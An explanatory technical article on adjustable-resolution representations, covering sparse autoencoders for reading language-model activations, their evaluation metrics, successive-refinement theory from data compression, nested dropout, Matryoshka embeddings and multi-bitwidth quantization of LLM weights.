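# Adjustable-resolution representations for reading model internals

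## Reading activations under a detail budget

An adjustable-resolution representation is an encoding that a user can shorten or lengthen after training and still read. Some image formats have worked this way for decades. The first part of the file gives a rough picture, and the rest sharpens it. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what neural networks compute internally, have begun to build similar readouts because most of their tools fix the level of detail at training time. For example, a tool fixed at fifty properties per word or punctuation mark reports as many for a comma as for a word in a dense contract.

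### Activations and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model holds a vector of numbers for the token, called an activation. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, this vector has 768 entries. Researchers can record all the neurons in a network at once and silence or stimulate any of them, as Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out.

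Interpreting the recording is harder, partly because its most obvious unit, the neuron, can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. A neuron is a single entry at a point where the network applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so a reader learns very little about the input from seeing it fire.

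The usual explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated in small artificial networks. A feature, meaning a property the model itself represents, corresponds to a direction in activation space rather than to a single entry of the activation vector. When a model represents more features than the vector has entries, some directions must overlap. This overlap rarely causes interference because most features are absent from most inputs.

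In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest possible case, two on-off features stored in one number as h = f₁ − f₂. A value of 1 means only the first feature is present, and −1 means only the second is. A value of 0 means either that neither is present or that both are and cancel out. If each feature appears independently on one input in a hundred, both appear together on one input in ten thousand, on average. A readout with a threshold is therefore nearly always correct, while the best linear readout captures only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

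Neurons can sometimes explain a behaviour compactly, though. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with subjects, and found that about 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of the behaviour. That is roughly as compact as an explanation built from learned features. The result depends on reading neurons inside the network's MLP sublayers, before the final projection. Circuits built from the same sublayers' outputs had to be about a hundred times larger.

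### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the form that Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, use, with simpler letters, it has two steps:

z = ReLU(E x + a)  (encoder)

x̂ = D z + b  (decoder)

Here x is the activation and x̂ its reconstruction. Each entry of z is the strength of one latent, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each latent has a row of the matrix E, which determines when it fires, and a column of D, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The vectors a and b are learned offsets. Training reduces the squared distance between x and x̂, while a penalty or a hard limit keeps most entries of z at zero. The TopK variant keeps the k largest latents for each input and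 sets the rest to zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes a TopK autoencoder trained on GPT-4 activations. Researchers say "latent" rather than "feature" because they have not yet established that latents correspond to features.

As a toy example, suppose each activation is a vector of two numbers and the SAE has three latents, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder takes the dot product of the input with each direction and subtracts 0.2, and b is zero.

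- Input A is (3, 1). The encoder computes 2.8, 0.8 and −2.8, and ReLU turns the last into 0. The reconstruction is (2.8, 0.8), with a squared error of 0.08.
- Input B is (−1.2, −1.6). Only the third latent fires, at 1.8. The reconstruction is (−1.08, −1.44), with a squared error of 0.04.

A dictionary may be unnecessary when researchers already know which property to look for. They can instead train a probe, a small classifier, on labelled examples of, say, harmful and harmless requests. A probe is often just a weighted sum of the activation's entries followed by a threshold. If it succeeds, it shows that the information is readable, but not that the model relies on it. Shi and colleagues describe earlier work in which single neurons detected French text. Disabling one such neuron raised loss by 8% in a 70-million-parameter model and by 0.2% in a 6.9-billion-parameter model.

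### Three scores and their blind spots

The commonest measure of an SAE is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) ÷ (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the mean activation. Zero is perfect, and 1 is no better than guessing the mean every time. Many papers report explained variance, which is one minus FVU. In the toy case the mean error is 0.06 and the variance 6.10, so FVU is about 0.01.

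FVU weights each direction by its variance, whether or not the model uses it. Shi and colleagues cite an SAE in which 593 latents clustered around one high-variance direction, although scrambling that direction barely changed the model's output beyond the first token. An SAE can also reconstruct activations well without finding the directions that compose them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some common and most rare. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three found only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common, and the best, TopK, found 43%.

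A second measure is how much worse the model predicts the next token when the activation is replaced with its reconstruction. This comes closer to what matters, but the raw loss is hard to interpret, and papers convert it to a score in different ways. A popular method compares the damage with the damage from setting the activation to zero. By that standard, Gao and colleagues' largest SAE for GPT-4 preserved 98.2% of performance, but zeroing a layer is so destructive that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. By their own preferred standard, the same substitution left a model about as good as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, divide the original loss by the loss after substitution, so percentages from different papers are rarely comparable. None of these versions measures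 whether a person can understand the latents, and an average over ordinary text will barely change if the reconstruction loses a rare but dangerous feature.

Automated interpretability scores aim to measure directly how well a latent can be understood. One language model reads passages on which the latent fires and writes an explanation, and a second uses that explanation to predict where the latent fires in new text. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes the three usual tests. In simulation, the second model predicts the latent's strength at each token. In detection, it picks out the passages that contain a firing. In fuzzing, it judges whether the highlighted tokens are the ones on which the latent fires.

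These scores have sometimes been high for poor explanations and uninteresting latents. Gao and colleagues mention a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" scored well for this unit despite being far too broad. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, and in the larger models these SAEs scored close to those trained on real models. The random models' latents tended to fire on one or a few specific tokens, which makes them easy to describe but not very interesting. In Korznikov and colleagues' comparison, SAEs with partly random components scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

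Small differences in these scores are especially suspect. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, rescored one SAE five times and concluded that a gap below about 0.016 between two single runs could be chance. Chanin also compared four nested SAEs that differed only in their number of levels, and the differences in their automated interpretability scores were indistinguishable from retraining noise. Different measures can also disagree. In *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of SAE tests, nested dictionaries were far better at keeping concepts apart but slightly worse at reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single satisfactory measure in 2023 and did not find one, and nobody seems to have found one since.

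### Five budgets

A detail budget is the limit someone sets on a readout. In papers, the words "smaller", "sparser" and "coarser", when applied to representations, can refer to any of five quantities.

In a dense vector, such as the embedding a search engine stores for a document, nearly every entry is non-zero. Keeping only the first 256 of 768 entries shortens every input's vector by two thirds. The order of entries is normally arbitrary, so this discards important and trivial information alike, unless the model was trained with the Matryoshka method, which applies a separate loss to each of several prefixes of the vector.

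**Dictionary width** is the total number of latents. Narrowing the dictionary deletes some latents for all inputs, but an input that didn't activate them loses no detail.

**Active count.** Lowering k keeps the whole dictionary and removes the weakest latents on each input. The toy SAE shows how differently this cut falls:

| Readout | Squared error on A | Squared error on B | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
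| Full SAE | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| One active latent per input | 1.04 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| First two latents only | 0.08 | 4.00 | 0.33 |

Input A needs two latents at once, so the lower active count makes its reconstruction worse. Input B needs only one latent, but the narrower dictionary lacks it. A wider dictionary can also compensate for a lower active count. Gao and colleagues observe that, in the extreme case, an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving each possible activation its own latent, but its latents would be uninformative.

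**Compute spent by a classifier.** A monitor that runs on every message may have to use little compute. Cutting its compute removes later layers or later checks but leaves the activation whole. In a cascade, where only uncertain cases go on to checks that use more compute, the budget is an average, and two messages can receive very different amounts of scrutiny. SAE width is also partly a compute budget. Peter and Søgaard note that halving the width halves the work of encoding, which takes about six times as much compute as decoding when the code is very sparse. Lowering k saves almost none of the encoding compute, since a TopK encoder has to compute every candidate before it can pick the k largest.

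**Limiting the words or concepts shown to a person** affects only the display. If an SAE has eighty active latents and an analyst sees the top ten, the other seventy still contribute to the reconstruction. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, treat this limit as separate from the quality of the dictionary. Even if every latent matched exactly one concept, no human could use an explanation made up of a thousand latents active on one input.

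The choice of which items to keep is also a concern. Across the SAEs tested, the ten most frequently firing latents supplied a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and over 30% in some. These dominant latents were systematically less interpretable than the rest. Scores that weight all latents equally hide this, and a short list sorted by strength may well put the less interpretable latents at the top.

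### Quality against budget

Gao and colleagues take the term "progressive code" from image compression, where it describes a signal that can be reconstructed reasonably well from a partial transmission. Peter and Søgaard want an SAE to reconstruct its input well from the first G latents, for any G up to the full width, and they call this behaviour graceful degradation.

Let Q(m) be the quality of a readout cut to budget m. Degradation is graceful if the curve falls gradually as m shrinks, with no sudden drop and no stretch where extra detail lowers quality. TopK SAEs can get worse with extra detail at active counts well above the one used in training. Each curve describes one quality measure and one kind of budget, so the same tool can have a smooth FVU curve and an uneven interpretability curve. Other settings can also change with the budget. When Peter and Søgaard shrink the dictionary,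 they reduce the active count k in proportion, so a cut from 65,536 latents to 16,384 also takes k from, for instance, 256 to 64. Part of the lost quality then comes from the lower k.

The established alternative to an adjustable tool is a sweep, a set of separate tools trained at different sizes. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries from 512 to 131,072 latents on the same small model. Bussmann and colleagues say that training a sweep and evaluating each member is the recommended practice and that it takes a lot of resources. An analyst who has labelled one dictionary must also start again with the next, because latent 65 in a small SAE is unrelated to latent 65 in a large one. In a nested tool, the same latent appears at every size that includes it, so its label can carry over if it is still true.

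The first question is whether the shortened readout is as good as one trained at that size. Suppose Q*(m) is the quality of a tool trained only for budget m, on the same data and with comparable effort. The gap between Q*(m) and Q(m) is the quality lost by making the tool adjustable. A smooth curve is not evidence that this gap is small, since a tool's quality can decline gradually as the budget shrinks and still be mediocre at every setting.

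The second question is whether the shortened readout still means the same thing. In a plain ReLU SAE, each latent's strength depends only on the input and its own row of the encoder, so deleting other latents doesn't change its firing. TopK keeps only the strongest latents, so one that was excluded at full width may fire once stronger ones are deleted. Even if the remaining latents fire as before, an inactive latent can mean something different after a cut. With a full dictionary, it is some evidence that its feature is absent. After a cut, the latent that would have fired may be missing, and the general latent that remains may not fire on that case because of feature absorption. When the toy SAE is cut to its first two latents, it returns zeros for input B, as it does for an activation that contains no features.

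## When a code can be cut short without loss

Data compression has an exact counterpart to the gap between an adjustable tool and one built for a single budget. The budget is the number of bits, and quality is measured by average error. Theorists have proved that the gap is zero for some kinds of data.

### The fewest bits for a given error

In compression, a source is a random process that produces samples, such as the brightness of successive pixels. A code turns a sample X into bits and the bits into a reconstruction X̂. A distortion measure d(x, x̂), often the squared difference, scores the error. The rate-distortion function R(D) is the smallest number of bits per sample that can hold the average distortion to D or less. Equitz and Cover (1991), in *Successive Refinement of Information*, write it as

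R(D) = min I(X; X̂), over all p(x̂ | x) with E[d(X, X̂)] ≤ D

The mutual information I(X; X̂) is the average number of bits that X̂ provides about X. The minimum is over all rules, including randomized ones, that turn x into x̂ and meet the limit D. In general, codes can approach R(D) only by encoding long blocks of independent samples together.

In successive refinement, a sender describes the data at R₁ bits per sample, with distortion D₁, and later appends more bits, which bring the total to R₂ and the distortion down to D₂. Sending the data in two stages loses nothing if R₁ = R(D₁) and R₂ = R(D₂), because the short message and the long one are then each as good as any code designed for that length alone. A source is successively refinable if this is possible for every pair of distortion levels.

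Equitz and Cover proved that a description can be refined from D₁ to D₂ without loss exactly when some optimal coarse description X̂₁ and some optimal fine description X̂₂ form a Markov chain with the source, X → X̂₂ → X̂₁. This means that anyone who has the fine description learns nothing more about X from the coarse one.

A message that contains both a coarse and a fine code wastes bits if the fine code doesn't determine the coarse one. Suppose the coarse code sorts prices into 3-dollar bins and the fine code sorts them into 2-dollar bins. A price of $2.50 falls in the coarse bin $0–3 and the fine bin $2–4. Together, the bins narrow the price to $2–3, so the message uses bits on a distinction the fine code doesn't make. With 4-dollar and 2-dollar bins, the fine bin determines the coarse one, so no bits are wasted.

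The general argument has the same shape. The full message determines both reconstructions, so it must carry at least

I(X; X̂₁, X̂₂) = I(X; X̂₂) + I(X; X̂₁ | X̂₂)

bits per sample. The term I(X; X̂₂) is at least R(D₂), by the definition of R. The other term is whatever the coarse description contains about X that the fine one lacks. Unless it is zero, the total exceeds R(D₂). If it is zero, a tree-shaped code does the job: each coarse codeword has its own list of fine codewords, and the encoder picks the best coarse codeword and then the best entry on its list. As Tuncel and Rose (2003), in *Additive Successive Refinement*, recount, V. Koshelev had already shown that the Markov condition is sufficient, and Equitz and Cover showed that it is also necessary.

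### One Gaussian number, and many

A quantizer divides the number line into cells and replaces every value in a cell with a single reconstruction value. Max (1960) computed the best quantizers for one Gaussian number under squared error in *Quantizing for Minimum Distortion*. Each reconstruction value in these quantizers is the mean of its cell, and each threshold between cells is halfway between the reconstruction values on either side. The thresholds and errors below, for mean 0 and variance 1, come from Linköping University's *Tables and Formulas for Image Coding and Data Compression* (2023). The last column is the lowest error possible under R(D) at the same number of bits.

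| Bits | Thresholds | Squared error | Limit for long blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.3634 | 0.2500 |
| 2 | 0, ±0.9816 | 0.1175 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | 0, ±0.5005, ±1.0500, ±1.7479 | 0.0345 | 0.0156 |

The 2-bit quantizer refines the 1-bit one, because it keeps the threshold at 0 and splits each half in two. The 3-bit quantizer does not refine the 2-bit one, because the 2-bit threshold at 0.9816 falls inside the 3-bit cell from 0.5005 to 1.0500. The values 0.9 and 1.0 therefore have different 2-bit codes but the same 3-bit code. Adding a bit to a code can only split cells, so the 3-bit code cannot be the 2-bit code with a bit added.

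Equitz and Cover use this example to show that the best use of three bits requires knowing in advance that three will be available. But if a designer keeps the 2-bit thresholds and adds the best possible third bit, with new thresholds near ±0.47 and ±1.69, the error is 0.0348 instead of 0.0345. That is an increase of less than 1%, even though the condition for refinement without loss isn't met.

For long blocks of independent Gaussian values even this penalty disappears. Here

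R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D)

where σ² is the variance. With σ² = 1, a distortion of 1/4 takes ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit per value, and 1/16 takes ½ log₂ 16 = 2 bits. Suppose the sender starts with the 1-bit description. The remaining error has variance 1/4, and reducing it to 1/16 takes ½ log₂((1/4)/(1/16)) = 1 more bit. The total is 2 bits, the same as for going straight to 1/16.

The variances also sum to 1, as the theorem requires, with 3/4 from the coarse reconstruction, 3/16 from the correction and 1/16 from the remaining error. All three are independent, so the fine description is the coarse one plus a correction.

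Coding in stages also reduces the computation needed to find a codeword. For a block of ten values at 2 bits each, a one-step encoder compares the block with 2²⁰ codewords, about a million. A two-stage encoder compares it with 2¹⁰ and then another 2¹⁰, about two thousand in all. *Strong Successive Refinability and Rate-Distortion-Complexity Tradeoff* (No, Ingber and Weissman, 2015) develops this into a way to speed up ordinary, single-budget compression. The paper also shows that the result does not depend on infinitely long blocks. A Gaussian code of block length n needs extra rate in proportion to 1/√n, and refinement adds nothing to that term.

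### Sources that resist refinement

Equitz and Cover also constructed a source that cannot be refined without loss. It takes the values 1, 2 and 3, and the error is the absolute difference. The middle value is rare, with probability below about 0.17, and the outer two are equally likely. At some low rates the best code uses all three reconstruction values, since guessing 2 keeps the error to at most 1 when bits are scarce. At some higher rates it uses only 1 and 3, with an error of 1 whenever a 2 occurs. The coarse description then contains information about X that the fine description lacks, so the Markov condition fails.

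*Failure of successive refinement for symmetric Gaussian mixtures* (Chow and Berger, 1997) gives a more natural example, an equal mixture of two Gaussians with the same variance, centred at −μ and μ. The mixture is not refinable, even though each Gaussian is refinable on its own.

Whether a code can be cut short without loss also depends on how error is measured. In *Successive Refinement of Vector Sources Under Individual Distortion Criteria*, Nayak, Tuncel and colleagues studied pairs of correlated Gaussian values with a separate error target for each member of the pair. They found that lossless refinement fails for some combinations of targets. When the coarse stage was optimal, the loss at the fine stage was up to 0.161 bits, or up to 0.5 bits in a degenerate case where each stage serves only one member of the pair.

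For squared error, Lastras and Berger (2001) proved in *All sources are nearly successively refinable* that any source of independent, identically distributed samples has a refinable code that loses at most half a bit per sample at each stage. If the coarse stage must lose nothing, the fine stage loses at most 1 bit. Feng and Effros (2003), in *Improved bounds for the rate loss of multiresolution source codes*, lowered these figures to 0.3802 and 0.7250 for two-stage codes. They also showed that if the fine stage must lose nothing, the coarse stage loses less than 1.1610 bits.

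Whether half a bit per sample is a small enough loss to justify "nearly" depends on the rate. An extra half bit lengthens a code that uses ten bits per sample by only 5%, but it lengthens a one-bit code by 50%. At high rates, half a bit per sample changes the squared error by a factor of two.

All these results assume that someone planned for the shorter versions. Cohen, Draper and colleagues (2003) studied what they call bit stealing, where someone must shrink an existing code that wasn't designed for it. Under squared error and at high resolution, the lack of planning adds a further loss of at most half a bit, or 3 decibels, for a broad class of sources. But their method quantizes the compressed data again to produce a new code. Their bound doesn't cover deleting the tail of a neural network's code, which is much cruder.

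### Nested dropout

Neural networks need a training method that produces the ordering. Rippel, Gelbart and Adams (2014), in *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout*, proposed one for autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a code of K units and then reconstruct it. Ordinary dropout switches off units independently at random during training. Nested dropout always removes a tail:

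1. The encoder computes all K units for an example.
2. The training program samples a cut-off b, with probability p(b) = (1 − ρ)ρᵇ⁻¹, so short codes are the most common.
3. It sets units b + 1 to K to zero and decodes the rest.
4. It updates the network to reduce the reconstruction error.

Averaged over cut-offs, the loss is

C = Σ p(b) · C_b, summed over b = 1, …, K

where C_b is the reconstruction error from the first b units. Unit 1 survives every cut, while unit 50 survives only when b is at least 50. Information that reduces the error a lot is therefore worth the most in the early units.

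Rippel and colleagues studied a nearly linear autoencoder, with a linear or sigmoid encoder, a linear decoder and no more units than input dimensions. They proved that if every p(b) is above zero, every optimal solution of the nested problem is also an optimal solution of the ordinary problem with all K units. Ordering the units therefore does not increase the minimum reconstruction error when all K are kept.

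The proof relies on principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, then second most, and so on. For every b, the first b principal components give the lowest possible error for a linear code of b units. Using the components in order therefore minimizes every term of the sum at once, so any other optimal solution must do the same. If the decoder's directions must also be orthonormal (perpendicular and of length one), the optimum is unique and consists of the principal components in order of variance.

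Suppose the data have variances of 9, 4 and 1 along three perpendicular directions. An ordinary linear autoencoder with two units must cover the first two directions, leaving an error of 1, but it can use any pair of axes in their plane. If its axes lie at 45 degrees to those directions, keeping one unit captures (9 + 4)/2 = 6.5 of the total variance of 14 and leaves an error of 7.5. An autoencoder trained with nested dropout also has an error of 1 with both units, but it puts the variance-9 direction first, so keeping one unit leaves an error of 5.

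Deep networks have no such guarantee, and their later units barely train because most cuts remove them. With ρ = 0.9, the 100th unit survives about three cuts in 100,000. Rippel and colleagues therefore froze the early units once they had converged and moved on to the later ones. They used the resulting order to speed up search. They stored a million images as ordered 2,048-bit codes in a tree, where each successive bit selects a branch, and found matches in about 200 microseconds per query, 15,000 times faster than scanning the whole list.

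They also interpret p(b) as the share of recipients whose connection can carry only b units of a broadcast, so training minimizes the average error over that population. Choosing p(b) therefore means forecasting how often people will use each budget, and an adjustable tool may do badly at a budget its designer thought unlikely. Quantizer designers made a similar compromise in the 1990s. Jafarkhani and Tarokh (1999), in *Design of Successively Refinable Trellis-Coded Quantizers*, describe earlier work that minimized a weighted average of the error at each stage, because optimizing every stage at once is usually impossible. Matryoshka training has the same form but uses a few fixed prefixes instead of a random cut-off, and some ordered SAEs use nested dropout directly.

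### Codebooks that can be dropped

Babaoglu, Chen and Khisti (2026), in *Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks*, applied refinement theory to the weights of language models. They started from AQLM, a compression method that splits each weight matrix into groups of eight weights and approximates each group as a sum of vectors, one from each of several codebooks. Each codebook holds 256 vectors, so choosing one takes 8 bits, or 1 bit per weight, and a model with five codebooks is a 5-bit model.

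AQLM trains its codebooks jointly and in no particular order. When Babaoglu and colleagues trained five and then dropped two, the model's predictions collapsed. Their own method, Drop-by-Drop, adds up the errors of the partial sums:

L = Σ αₖ L⁽ᵏ⁾, summed over k = 1, …, M

where L⁽ᵏ⁾ is the error in the layer's output when only the first k of the M codebooks are in use, and the weights αₖ sum to 1. They proved that independent Gaussian weights are successively refinable under this kind of output error. Real weights have heavier tails than a Gaussian, so before compression they apply a rotation that makes the distribution more Gaussian.

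The results below, for one stored file per model, are perplexities on C4, a collection of web text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

| Model | 5 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 8.79 | 8.98 | 9.49 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.51 | 10.93 | 12.27 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.63 | 9.38 | 11.53 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 17.87 | 19.99 | 27.67 |

On Llama 3 8B, an earlier adjustable method called Any-Precision LLM scored 9.68, 10.28 and 13.14. Models compressed separately for each size remained the benchmark, and Drop-by-Drop generally came close to them but did not match them everywhere. The effect of shortening the code also varied a lot between models. Going from 5 bits to 3 raised perplexity by 8% in the largest Qwen model and by 55% in the smallest.

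These scores come from a version trained with half of the loss on the 3-codebook prefix and half on all five codebooks. The 4-bit setting had no loss term of its own, but its perplexity was between those of the other two settings for every model. So a setting can work without its own loss term, at least when it lies between two settings that have one.

### What changes with sparse dictionaries

Nobody seems to have proved a refinement theorem for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), so applying these results to them is an inference. The guarantee that a code can be ordered without loss fails even in a very small case. Suppose activations are (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1), each a third of the time, as if two features were present separately or together. There is no offset, and each unit takes the strength that gives the lowest error. A linear code allows negative strengths, but a sparse dictionary, such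 as a ReLU SAE, does not.

| Code | Error with one unit | Error with two |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, starting with the diagonal (1, 1) | 1/3 | 0 |
| Sparse dictionary of (1, 0), then (0, 1) | 2/3 | 0 |
| Sparse dictionary starting with the diagonal (1, 1) | 1/3 | 1/6 |

The linear code is optimal at both lengths because its second unit can point along (1, −1) and take either sign. Without negative strengths, no ordered pair achieves both 1/3 and 0, because the best single latent is a blend of the two features, while the best pair is the features themselves. Rippel and colleagues' proof requires one solution that is best at every length, which doesn't exist here. Real SAEs depart further from the proof's conditions because they have many more latents than input dimensions.

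The Gaussian results also fit activations poorly. A feature that is absent from most inputs and clearly present in a few has a distribution with a spike at zero and a separate hump, which looks more like a mixture than a single bell curve. Chow and Berger's theorem covers only one symmetric mixture, so it doesn't prove that activations can't be refined without loss, but there is little reason to assume that they can.

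SAE decoders also build their reconstructions purely by addition. Tuncel and Rose showed that this restriction can require extra bits even when the source is refinable. Their example is a source with two values. If the values are 0 and 1, the coarse guesses are 0.2 and 0.8, and the fine guesses are 0.1 and 0.9, then the right correction is +0.1 or −0.7 after a coarse guess of 0.8, but −0.1 or +0.7 after 0.2. A general decoder can look up the correction that suits the coarse guess, while an additive one must use the same list of corrections after both. For Gaussian sources addition requires no extra bits, which is one reason Babaoglu and colleagues' additive codebooks suit their theorem better than a sparse dictionary would. Matching pursuit, which chooses latents one at a time to fit what earlier ones left over, at least adapts the order to each input.

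The half-bit ceiling is also too loose to be reassuring. Even Feng and Effros's tighter figure of 0.38 bits per entry allows a loss of about 292 bits over the 768 entries of a GPT-2 small activation. Specifying which 32 of 32,768 latents fired takes about 362 bits, not counting their strengths, so the permitted loss is nearly as large as the list of active latents. This comparison only gives a sense of scale, because the entries of an activation are not independent samples.

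The Markov condition also allows the coarse description to be any noisy summary of the fine one, even one a person can't interpret. In the example above, the diagonal latent is the best one-latent code by squared error, but it fires on all three inputs without indicating which feature is present.

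## Embeddings trained to work at several lengths

For deep networks, the evidence on shortening representations has to come from experiments. Most of these use embeddings, the vectors that networks use to represent whole images or texts. A search engine computes an embedding for every document in advance and compares each query's embedding with them. Storage and search time both grow with the length of the vectors, so vectors that still work when shortened make search cheaper.

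### One vector, several losses

Kusupati, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Matryoshka Representation Learning*, introduced the standard method. Their main example is ResNet50, an image network that turns a picture into a vector of 2,048 entries and then assigns it to one of 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Training has four steps:

1. The designer chooses a set M of lengths, in this case 8, 16, 32 and so on, doubling up to 2,048. That makes nine lengths.
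2. The network computes the full embedding z of an image once.
3. For each length m in M, a separate linear classifier reads only the first m entries and predicts the class.
4. The training program computes a loss for each prediction, adds up the nine losses with weights, and updates the network and all the classifiers together.

For an image with label y, the total loss is

L = Σ cₘ · ℓ(W⁽ᵐ⁾ z₁:ₘ, y), summed over m in M

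where z₁:ₘ is the prefix of length m, W⁽ᵐ⁾ is its classifier, ℓ is the ordinary classification loss and cₘ is the weight, which is 1 for every length in the main experiments. As in nested dropout, the early entries matter most: the first eight affect all nine losses, while entries 1,025 to 2,048 affect only one.

The nine classifiers together have about twice as many weights as the one for the full vector. A smaller variant has only the full-vector classifier and uses its first m columns for the prefix of length m. Sharing the classifier this way lowered accuracy at 8 entries from 66.6% to 56.7%, but the difference was less than 0.6 percentage points at 32 entries or more.

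Search engines usually scale embeddings to length 1 and compare them by dot product. A prefix of such a vector is shorter than 1, by an amount that varies between documents, so it needs rescaling. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *X-Embedding*, write this as

zₘ(x) = h(x)₁:ₘ ÷ ‖h(x)₁:ₘ‖

where h(x) is the network's output for text x. Suppose a query has the two-entry prefix (1, 0) and two documents have (0.5, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.6). Without rescaling, the second document scores higher, by 0.6 to 0.5. With rescaling, the first scores higher, by 0.98 to 0.71, because it points in almost the same direction as the query. Kusupati and colleagues rescale each prefix during training too, wherever the ordinary version of a model normalizes its output.

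The weights cₘ let a designer favour some lengths over others. When Kusupati and colleagues doubled the weight of the 8-entry loss, accuracy at 8 entries rose from 66.6% to 69.5%, while accuracy at 512 entries or more fell by at most 0.1 points. Wu and colleagues built a patent search model for use at 64 or 1,024 entries and weighted the two losses 0.6 and 0.4 respectively. All their comparisons use the 64-entry version, so they don't show how much this emphasis reduces performance at full length.

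The method has spread widely. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) lists Google's Gemini Embedding and Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding among the models that use it, and Bussmann and colleagues applied it to sparse autoencoders.

### Against separately trained models

Kusupati and colleagues also trained nine ordinary ResNet50 models, one for each length. The table below gives the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbour in the training set belongs to the right class. Two columns show results for embeddings from the ordinary 2,048-entry model, shortened after training. For one column, they kept only the first entries of each embedding. For the other, they used singular value decomposition (SVD), a close relative of principal component analysis, to find the most important directions in the embeddings and kept only those.

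| Entries | Ordinary, first entries | Ordinary, SVD | Trained for this length | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.4 | 19.1 | 58.9 | 62.2 |
| 16 | 12.1 | 46.0 | 66.8 | 67.9 |
| 64 | 49.9 | 67.0 | 69.4 | 70.2 |
| 256 | 65.8 | 70.7 | 69.7 | 70.6 |
| 512 | 68.8 | 71.1 | 70.2 | 70.8 |
| 2,048 | 71.2 | 71.2 | 71.2 | 71.0 |

At 8 entries, the Matryoshka model beat the separate model by 3.3 points, and at 2,048 entries it trailed by 0.2. So in this experiment an adjustable embedding was about as good as a set of single-length ones, and better at short lengths. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of a few tenths of a point could be chance.

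Nesting reduced accuracy more for other models in the same paper. BERT, a text model that learns by filling in missing words, got 65.0% of them right at full length with nesting and 65.5% without. The drop was larger for ALIGN, which learns from pairs of images and captions, on a test of matching photographs to class names without further training. It scored 62.3% at full length with nesting and 66.4% without.

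Kusupati and colleagues also combined lengths, using 16 entries to draw up a shortlist of 200 images and then all 2,048 to rerank it. This was as accurate as searching with full vectors and 14 times faster in practice. On a harder collection with 4,202 classes, they needed 64 entries to draw up the shortlist, and the search was only 6 times faster. None of this reduces the computation needed to produce the embedding, since the network has to run in full whatever length the search engine keeps.

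Short prefixes preserve broad categories better than narrow ones. When Kusupati and colleagues merged classes into 30 broad groups, such as garments, snakes and songbirds, accuracy fell from 90.2% with the full vector to 85.6% with the first 8 entries, a much smaller drop than for the original classes. A typical error with 8 entries was to name the wrong species of snake. Using more entries did not always help, since for about 4.6% of images some shorter prefix gave the right class and the full vector gave the wrong one.

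The order of entries also matters in text models. *Peeling the Matryoshka* (2026) tested three Matryoshka models, comparing prefixes of their vectors with the same number of entries taken from a shuffled order or from the end of the vector. A document's nearest neighbours shared its narrowest subject category more often when prefixes were used, and the advantage was largest at short lengths.

### Lengths without a loss of their own

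A designer can only train a handful of lengths, but users may want others. Kusupati and colleagues therefore tested the ResNet50 model halfway between its trained lengths. Accuracy was 62.2% at 8 entries, 65.9% at 12 and 67.9% at 16, so the untrained length scored slightly above the midpoint of its neighbours. Results at longer untrained lengths were similarly smooth. The nested ALIGN model, whose trained lengths included 12 and 24 entries but not 16, scored 43.6% at 12, 49.1% at 16 and 56.4% at 24.

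Hua and Xiao (2026) ran a similar test on binary codes in *Matryoshka Hash Representations for Model-Aware Compact Semantic Retrieval*. They compress each document to 256 bits, so a search engine can store 32 bytes instead of 3,072. They also train the first 64 bits and the first 128 bits to work as codes on their own. Their measure, nDCG@10, scores the top ten search results from 0 to 1, with more credit for relevant documents near the top.

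One run trained only the 64-bit and 256-bit codes. The 128-bit prefix scored 0.488 without its own loss, compared with 0.500 with it. This small gap may be an overestimate, because the same recipe with all three losses averaged 0.495 over five runs.

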